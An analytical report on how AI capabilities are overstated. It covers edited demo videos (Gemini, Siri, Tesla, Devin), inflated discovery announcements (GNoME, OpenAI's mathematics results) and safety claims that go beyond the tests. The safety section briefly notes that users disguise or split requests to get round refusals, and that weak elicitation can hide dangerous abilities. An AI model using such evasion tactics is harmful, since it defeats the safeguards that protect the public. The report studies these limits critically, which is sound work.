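|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material when someone squeezes the duck | A still image, then a typed note that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball through a live shuffle | The ball's starting position, stills of the swaps, two worked examples |
| Map game | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game and sample turns |
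| Rock, paper, scissors | Gemini recognises the game from hand gestures | One image of all three gestures and "Hint: it's a game" |

For the cup trick, Chen numbered the cups and wrote the starting position as "empty, empty, ball". Two example turns followed, each with images of a swap and the correct new position typed underneath. The model got a swap without an answer only after these examples. It correctly identified the swapped cups as 1 and 3 and updated the ball's position. This was respectable reasoning from pictures for 2023, but following a ball through a moving shuffle is a different task. Chen also said the model sometimes failed, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups.

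Google disclosed some of the editing. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) records where each disclosure appeared. An opening caption read "Sequences shortened throughout." The description below the video, which viewers had to expand by clicking "more", added that Google had reduced latency (the delay before a reply) and shortened the model's outputs. A link beside it led to Chen's post.

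These disclaimers were true, but they covered only speed and length. Anyone who reads that Google reduced the latency will picture the same spoken conversation with longer pauses, because the statement implies that such a conversation took place. Admitting to one edit may even have made viewers less suspicious of others. The information that would have corrected this impression was in a linked tutorial for developers, but readers had to work out from its prompts that the model heard and saw nothing live.

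Google defended the material as authentic. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called the video "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023). Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, made the same point and added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023). Vinyals's description is reasonable for a concept film, but "hands-on" in the video's title suggests something that already exists.

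The defence is also weak for the map scene. Google told the BBC that the voiceover came directly from the written prompts, but the voice asks Gemini to come up with a game, while the prompt in Chen's post already includes one. Chen covers only some of the prompts, so someone may have typed the spoken request as well. Still, The Decoder's word "fake" is too strong for the answers themselves. Vinyals posted a recording of Gemini handling similar images and prompts, and the BBC judged the model impressive and about as capable as GPT-4.

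Nine months later the National Advertising Division (NAD), a US advertising industry self-regulatory body, looked into the video. Google agreed to unlist the standalone version and show the video only alongside Chen's post, as described in BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). NAD did not rule on whether the video was misleading. According to Mon, NAD had no concern about people who saw the video and the post together.

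### Apple's Siri advertisements

Google's model produced the answers in the video, but Apple advertised features that it had not finished. At its developer conference in June 2024, it showed a version of its assistant, Siri, that could understand what was on the screen, draw on information stored on the user's phone ("personal context") and take actions across apps. It promoted these features again in September with the iPhone 16. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of someone from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it. Potential iPhone buyers anticipated the improved Siri more than any other feature, according to a Morgan Stanley survey described by CTV News.

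Apple announced a delay in March 2025 and pulled the advertisements, which had been running for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* quotes Bloomberg's report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told *The Wall Street Journal* that June that Apple had had a working version but could not make it reliable enough. The two accounts are compatible, because a prototype that works only on scripted requests is enough to make a commercial.

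*Apple Intelligence* (2025), an April decision by the National Advertising Division (NAD), is mainly about a web page. Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its page for Apple Intelligence, its name for the new AI features, and listed the features underneath. None of them was ready when the phone went on sale. The first Apple Intelligence software arrived on 28 October 2024, image tools and a link to ChatGPT on 11 December, and prioritised notifications on 31 March 2025. The new Siri functions had still not arrived. A footnote led to small print at the bottom of the page that read, "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months."

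NAD found that the small print was too far from the claims and contradicted the heading. It held that any limit on availability must be part of the main claim. During the inquiry, Apple added a bold line under each Siri feature to state that the feature was still in development, and NAD accepted this change. Apple permanently withdrew the Siri commercial, so NAD never judged the demonstration in it. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since become available, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

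Buyers had meanwhile sued, alleging that Apple had promoted abilities that did not exist. The terms of a $250 million settlement became public in May 2026. It covers roughly 36 million phones and pays $25 for each, or up to $95 if few people claim. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It maintained that it had advertised a phased rollout and had already delivered nearly two dozen features, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*.

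MacRumors reported in May that the settlement had preliminary approval, and so did Gioino (2026), in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*, but the judge did not grant it until 17 July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Claims close on 21 December 2026, and the final approval hearing is on 24 February 2027, according to Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*. The buyers' lawyers expect payments of at least $61 per phone. The order makes no determination on the merits, and no court has found that the advertisements were false, though a phrase like "false ad settlement" could easily leave that impression.

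The features shipped on 14 September 2026, two years after the phone they had helped to sell, so "Available Now" was inaccurate in 2024. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) lists all three abilities from 2024. Apple labelled the new assistant a beta and launched it only in English, as Gizmodo noted. Apple left out iPhones and iPads in the European Union and blamed EU competition law in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Early testing for Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found that the assistant could answer complex questions.

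Apple's demonstrations changed as well. At the June 2026 developer conference, many AI segments showed a person using the feature on an actual device, according to TechCrunch's *Apple’s WWDC AI demos looked more real after $250M false ad settlement* (2026). The reporter thought Apple wanted to avoid a repeat, which is plausible but only an inference. Apple still showed plenty of fully produced videos, and viewers can't tell from a "live-like" recording how many takes it needed.

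### Tesla's drive to the office

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California suburbs and parking itself. The opening text said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. Reuters reported his testimony the following January. The car had followed a predetermined route from Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto with the help of a 3D map, which customers' cars did not use. Drivers had taken control during test runs. The car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to film it parking with nobody inside. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what was possible to build, not what customers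 could get in 2016.

In a filing with California's motor vehicle department, Tesla reported that its test cars had driven 550 miles autonomously that October and November, with 182 disengagements, moments when the system or the driver ended autonomous control. That is about one every three miles. The filing does not separate runs for the video from other tests, but the rate suggests that an uninterrupted drive was selected rather than typical.

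Emails that Bloomberg obtained show that Musk told staff it was fine to hardcode parts of the demonstration, and that he would present it as what the car would be able to do in the future. The published video omits that qualification and opens with the text "The car is driving itself." It was still on Tesla's website when Reuters reported the testimony. A California judge has since ruled against Tesla over its product names, but that ruling did not depend on how the company made the video.

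### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent, as "the first AI software engineer". One of its launch videos showed Devin completing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and in the video's description Cognition invited people to watch Devin make money on "messy" tasks there. The job listing and the code were public, so Carl Brown, a veteran programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, checked them.

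Brown found that the client had wanted instructions for running an image-recognition model on a rented Amazon server. Devin instead ran the model itself and produced sample results. Several of the bugs it appeared to fix were in code it had written. Brown got the model running in about 36 minutes, while the timestamps in the video suggested Devin had taken more than six hours.

Checking one video cannot show how Devin usually performed. Three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI used it for a month and reported in January 2025 that it had succeeded at three of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and given inconclusive results on the other three. They also found it hard to predict which tasks it would complete. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, but the trial was much better evidence of Devin's typical performance than the launch video.

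### Where the missing facts were

| Video | What the company disclosed, and where | How the rest came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2023 | Shorter sequences and delays, in a caption and the description; prompts in a linked post | Press reports within two days | Google unlisted the standalone video |
| Siri, 2024 | Some features still to come, in a footnote on the web page | Apple announced the delay after about six months | Advertisement withdrawn, bold notices, settlement |
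| Tesla, 2016 | A person in the seat "for legal reasons", in the opening text | Former staff in 2021, testimony in 2022 | Video still online in January 2023 |
| Devin, 2024 | Parts of the job listing and the session, on screen | Brown repeated the task within a month | Outside users published their own trials |

Tesla's text was the most prominent of these disclosures and the most misleading, since it told viewers to ignore the one visible sign that the car might need help. Google published far more detail than the others, but not where most viewers would see it. NAD's solution for both Google and Apple was to move the explanation next to the claim. That seems sensible, but when NAD has no reliable survey, it uses its own expertise to judge what consumers understand, and its Apple decision cites no such survey. Nobody appears to have measured whether the bold notices changed what buyers believed.

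How soon the facts came out depended mostly on what outsiders could inspect. Brown could check a public repository, and reporters could read Google's own prompts, but the full account of Tesla's drive came out only through a lawsuit. In June 2026 Apple let developers test the new Siri on the same day it showed the assistant on stage, so they could try requests that were not in the script.

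## How are AI discoveries overstated when they are announced?

A discovery only has to happen once, so picking out the successful attempts, which makes demonstration videos misleading, does less harm here. Most of the overstatement comes from the word "discovered". Anyone who announces that an AI has discovered something implies that the result is correct, that it is new, that the AI did the work, that it matters and that it is useful in practice. Each of these needs its own evidence:

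| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The result is correct | A checked proof, a measurement, a repeat by another laboratory |
| It is new | A search of earlier work by people who know the field |
| The AI did the work | Prompts, logs, a record of what people decided |
| It matters | Expert judgement, later work that builds on it |
| It is useful in practice | Performance in ordinary use, at a cost someone will pay |

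People often show that an AI's result is correct and then talk as if they had also shown their other claims about it, such as that it is new. The ten solutions to Erdős problems credited to GPT-5 in October 2025 were already in print, so their correctness was no evidence that GPT-5 had found anything new. Li recommends that researchers publish each claim with a "paired non-claim", which names the tempting stronger statement that their evidence does not support.

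### Two million crystals

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning". Its system, GNoME, generated candidate crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones, and the results were added to the network's training data. A crystal counted as stable if its calculated energy was lower than that of any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Google compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

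The calculations support only the claim that these arrangements of atoms should be stable. They describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero and don't show that anyone can make these materials. Google also reported that laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That is decent evidence that the method works, but 736 is about 0.2% of the 380,000, and nobody had tried to make most of the others.

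Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "material", which to a chemist implies some use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper. The criticism undermines the announcement's title but not the paper's claim about calculated stability.

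A companion paper described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had mistaken for new, ordered ones. In January 2025 Microsoft announced a similar success for its MatterGen model, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then found that chemists had made the featured compound decades earlier. Google DeepMind has since announced plans for its own automated materials laboratory in Britain, which could provide the evidence that was missing in 2023. Li states that when such a laboratory makes a target compound, this does not automatically show that the compound is new.

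### Ten theorems and a withdrawn sentence

Mathematicians can avoid much of this overstatement because a computer can check a proof written in Lean. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. They included new limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space and the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object that finite ones cannot approximate in a particular way. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and Lean files for all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. Readers could confirm that the theorems were correct without waiting months for referees.

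OpenAI originally wrote that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians disagreed. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, traced the key step in the non-sofic proof to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. The theorem was new, but OpenAI was wrong to say that the field had made no progress.

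OpenAI's paper credited earlier work more carefully than the announcement did. It named the two earlier theorems, one by Gábor Kun and the other by Kun and Andreas Thom, as principal inputs, according to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network where Kun works. Kun had shown how to break certain approximations of a group into well-connected pieces, and Astra's argument adds a way of matching those pieces so that the Kun–Thom theorem applies. Fournier-Facio likewise said OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the rest.

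Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation, that the sphere-packing proof presented an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written as original. He said this pointed to research misconduct. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Human authors also often leave out citations in first drafts. Miller thinks the omissions are systematic, but two disputed results out of ten are too few to establish that.

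OpenAI removed the sentence within a week. The announcement now describes each result as one that "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) used the corrected "substantial progress" wording when Astra came out in September.

The cost figure is still ambiguous. OpenAI said the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000. Scientific American read this as the total, while Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, read it as the price of each solution. Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a grant on Astra would want to know that number, although failed attempts don't make the ten theorems any less true.

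### What the Navier–Stokes theorem covers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about them. According to statements A and B, a fluid whose motion starts smooth stays smooth forever if no external force acts on it. According to C and D, smooth motion can break down under a suitable smooth force. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that it had proved C and D.

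The theorem itself is in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. For every viscosity $\nu > 0$ there is a smooth force $f$, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, and a smooth flow with velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ for $0 \le t < 1$, such that

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0, \qquad u(\cdot,0)=0$$

The flow's energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. The hard part is keeping $f$ smooth while the flow blows up, since any flow satisfies the equation if $f$ is defined as whatever is left over on the left-hand side. The proof uses a vortex that shrinks and speeds up. The leftover force in a ring around the vortex's core would become infinite, so the construction adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose momentum cancels the part that diverges.

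This formal statement has to include the force $f$. Without it, the theorem would be false, because a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, and Lean would reject the proof. A writer can leave the force out of a prose summary without making an obvious error. The abstract of OpenAI's own paper describes a solution that "starts from rest and develops unbounded velocity" and doesn't mention a force. Specialists will infer one, but most reporters won't. The theorem settles the prize problem as the institute posed it, but it doesn't resolve A and B, the statements about unforced fluids.

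Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that errors can enter in the translation between human concepts and computer code. That risk is smaller when a problem has official wording, since a reader can compare it with the formal statement line by line.

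Several facts in the announcement that are not part of the theorem made the headlines. The BBC's headline was "OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours". The 88 hours are accurate as elapsed time, but the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. If it ran at that size throughout, it used about 100 years of agent time. The model was also unreleased, and OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Astra only wrote and checked the Lean version, so "Astra solved Navier–Stokes" would credit a commercially available product with the unreleased model's work.

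### Who did the work?

OpenAI's effort began after a rumour spread online at the start of September that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour exaggerated work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, on the Euler equations, which are Navier–Stokes without viscosity and carry no prize. OpenAI's staff believed the rumour, and it led to a real theorem in under a week. Altman confirmed that they tried the problems because of it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

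Buckmaster published a statement a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, the statement credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic strategy of using an external force to make a flow blow up. Buckmaster's papers also credit them. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-up to Uniformly Space-time Smooth Forcing*, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, does so in its title. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, does so in the first words of its abstract and includes a section on their use of AI. OpenAI's paper names neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa in its section on previous work.

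The rest of the statement is about OpenAI's conduct. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on them. According to passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He also accused Sébastien Bubeck of wanting Alpöge removed as an author, and disputed Bubeck's description of the proof as produced "with very little human input".

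Bubeck denied trying to take credit from Alpöge. He said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not sign. He apologised for asking on a call why anyone would risk their career over such accusations. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work before publication. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ and that its Euler result needs no force. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either side's account of the private conversations.

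The disagreement over human input is partly about what counts as input. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Bubeck argues that nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts can be true. The evidence supports "the AI produced the argument" much better than "the AI did it alone". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the AI in its headline, but the summary underneath begins "Mathematicians at OpenAI showed". The paper lists only "OPENAI" as its author, which, as the Belgian essay objects, makes it impossible to separate the staff's contribution from the agents'.

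Thom, whose theorem Astra had used, raised a similar question about the non-sofic group. Notebookcheck reports that he and a colleague had spent months working on the matching problem in ChatGPT, and that he considered OpenAI's answer about training data misleading. Outsiders can't confirm or dismiss either suspicion without the training records. Lean checks whether the proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

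### Does it matter?

Mathematicians usually take months or years to decide how important a result is. In June, before any of these announcements, Alper and colleagues complained that companies publicise results through press releases on a schedule set by the market, and that the reports then exaggerate the role of automated tools and undervalue earlier human work. They also objected to treating performance on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

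On 11 September Tao (2026) announced a joint declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that they described a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. In passages translated by Сизов (2026) in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, they add that companies often announce solutions too hastily to describe them properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They also argue that an AI's ideas never fully come to life unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Timothy Gowers, another medallist, refused to sign and explained his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

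Some of the coverage understated the results. Сизов calls OpenAI's proofs unverified, although Lean had checked them. The headline of Brumfiel (2026), *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, is stronger than the article's summary, which says the solution "isn't telling them much". Two weeks is also a short time to learn from a 165-page proof. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and by August it could list five papers that built on the disproof, one of which refutes another well-known conjecture for the real numbers.

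### Is it useful in practice?

Axios told readers in September that AI's growing ability in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That forecast is reasonable, but a correct theorem is weak evidence for it. One of Astra's ten results concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. The theorem establishes that even approximate answers are hard to find, within certain limits. OpenAI described the problem as "related to post-quantum cryptography", encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A hardness theorem of this kind concerns the worst cases, while an encryption scheme is safe only if the particular keys that people use are hard to break. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such encryption is secure, though OpenAI's description might lead a reader to think it does.

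In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI mentions aircraft design, weather forecasting and the study of blood flow as uses of the equations. It doesn't claim that the proof will improve any of them, and the theorem is no evidence that it will. The agents constructed a force that makes one special vortex blow up. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Finding out whether the air over a wing ever comes near such a point would take measurements or simulations of real flows. To support a claim of practical use, someone would have to use the result to produce, for example, a more accurate forecast or a cheaper design.

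## When do claims that a system is safe go beyond the tests?

Anyone who calls an AI system safe is predicting how it will behave in every future use from how it behaved in a limited set of tests. No number of passed tests can prove that a system will never fail, but such a prediction can still be reasonable. Engineers make similar predictions about bridges and state the load each bridge can carry, whereas companies often call an AI system safe without stating a comparable limit.

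### From "no failures" to "safe"

Suppose a company asks a chatbot 300 times for help with making a poison, and the chatbot refuses every time. The company can accurately report that the chatbot refused all 300 requests, but calling it safe goes beyond the test, because safety depends on several things that the refusals don't show.

The testers may have missed whole kinds of harm. A chatbot that never explains how to make a poison may still give bad medical advice or write convincing fraud emails, and testing it in English reveals little about how it answers in Zulu. The testers may also have tried less hard than a determined user, who disguises a request, splits it into innocent-looking parts or asks again. Weak elicitation, meaning little effort to draw out what a model can do, can lower any score. That hurts a company that wants a high benchmark score but helps one that is testing for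 dangerous abilities, because a model that does badly on those tests looks safe.

Ordinary use may differ from the test. Customers give a model long documents, tools and access to their email, whereas a tester may send a single question. Calling a system safe also requires deciding how many failures are acceptable and how serious they can be. A company that sets those limits after seeing the results can describe almost any result as reassuring.

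Even if the tests are otherwise perfect, their number limits what they can show. If the system fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

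Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, which allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The company would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in a million.

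The bound also assumes that the trials resemble use and that the testers notice every failure. If the 300 requests are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model treats every wording of a question alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%. If the grader spots only half of the failures, the bound doubles. People who want the system to fail also don't use it the way a random sample of customers would. If the system fails on 0.1% of attempts, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

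### Safety scores that follow capability

A test can include thousands of trials and still measure something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how easily companies could pass off capability gains as safety progress. They reasoned that if more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its safety score just by training a bigger model.

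To measure capability, they put models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find $PC_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

$$\text{Capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

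This single number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical and about zero when they are unrelated.

Some of the clearest results in "Safetywashing" concern alignment, which the paper defines as how well a system follows its operators' goals. Models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, had a 78.7% correlation with their general capability. For Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the correlation was 62.1%. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench tests capability as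 much as they do. But on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

A safety score can be meaningful even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes with drug doses is safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but add that they can do more harm when misused. They want to isolate "differential safety progress", meaning improvements that help safety more than they help everything else. That distinction should matter to someone deciding which research to fund as safety research, but not to a hospital choosing a model, which should care how safe the model is regardless of why.

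A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as the researchers point out. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The sample was also only 26 models, so a correlation of 62% has a 95% interval of very roughly 30% to 80%, even before accounting for how closely related many of the models are. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low, so the Arena result alone can't settle whether the true correlation is low.

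Another objection is that companies mostly advertise Arena ratings as evidence of quality rather than safety. The correlations therefore show only that safetywashing is possible. The paper's abstract says just that the overlap is "potentially enabling" the practice. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability alongside each benchmark, which would take little work and let readers judge for themselves. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) names the study as the closest model for its own audit, which similarly compares claims with evidence in academic papers about what AI can do.

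### Tests for dangerous abilities

On a test for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, a high score is a bad result. A company that publishes a high score and still calls the model safe has to explain why the model is safe despite that score. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain this.

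OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its model o3. On the first, according to the company, models were already close to the maximum score. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that threshold. A reasonable argument supports this conclusion, since answering written questions about laboratory problems is much easier than growing a pathogen. But OpenAI didn't make that argument or state what score would have changed its conclusion.

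Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain them. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology test could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy. In its next report, it noted only that the new models scored below that test's threshold.

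Stein-Perlman's other complaint was weak elicitation. Some of his examples involve large differences:

| Test | Company's figure | Later or outside figure | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of cyberattack tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
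| Anthropic, AI research tasks, Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | The evaluator METR ran the tasks |

Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be true, but its test was no evidence for it. Anthropic had stated in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman guessed that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason.

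His criticism of the missing explanations is stronger than his criticism of elicitation, because anyone can check it by reading the reports. His conclusion about elicitation goes further than his evidence. He concludes that reported capabilities are, overall, "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones, even though he calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that public information makes a systematic analysis impossible. A few striking examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

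Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI began to claim that their safeguards would stop people from misusing some of their models, rather than that the models were incapable of helping. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Claims about safeguards need evidence from people who try to break them.

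In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, these reports give an overall assessment of risk and the reasoning behind each decision to proceed, neither of which a system card has to include. This is close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for, and in March Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did it in a structured way. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and it commits to an outside review only if the model is extremely capable and the published report has significant redactions.

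One of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy supports the earlier criticism. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher danger level would trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. That incentive is a reason to read the 2025 assurances with caution, although it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

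The other companies' record is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), an outside grading of AI companies, put OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with external testers. Those reasons concern coverage and independence more than the missing explanations. External testing is also hard to interpret unless readers know who did it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most leave out information about the auditors' conflicts of interest and access to the model.

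The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's reply that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls. This is a fair point about who is responsible, but it also means that Mistral can't vouch for the safety of the finished product.

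Anthropic, for example, fixed a threshold in advance. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. The company assessed its own result, but it had published the deadline and the criterion beforehand. The result supports a claim about how well Anthropic can find jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how many remain.

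### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Reliability claims are easier to test than claims about catastrophes, because failures are common enough to count. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, have been a particular worry for lawyers since judges began penalising those who filed briefs citing invented cases. From 2023, legal publishers sold research tools that retrieve real documents and have a model write an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, told customers that its assistant did not make up facts.

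Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote just over 200 legal questions, including some with a false premise and some about law that had recently changed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%. Retrieval evidently helped a great deal, and the vendors could have accurately advertised "far fewer hallucinations than ChatGPT".

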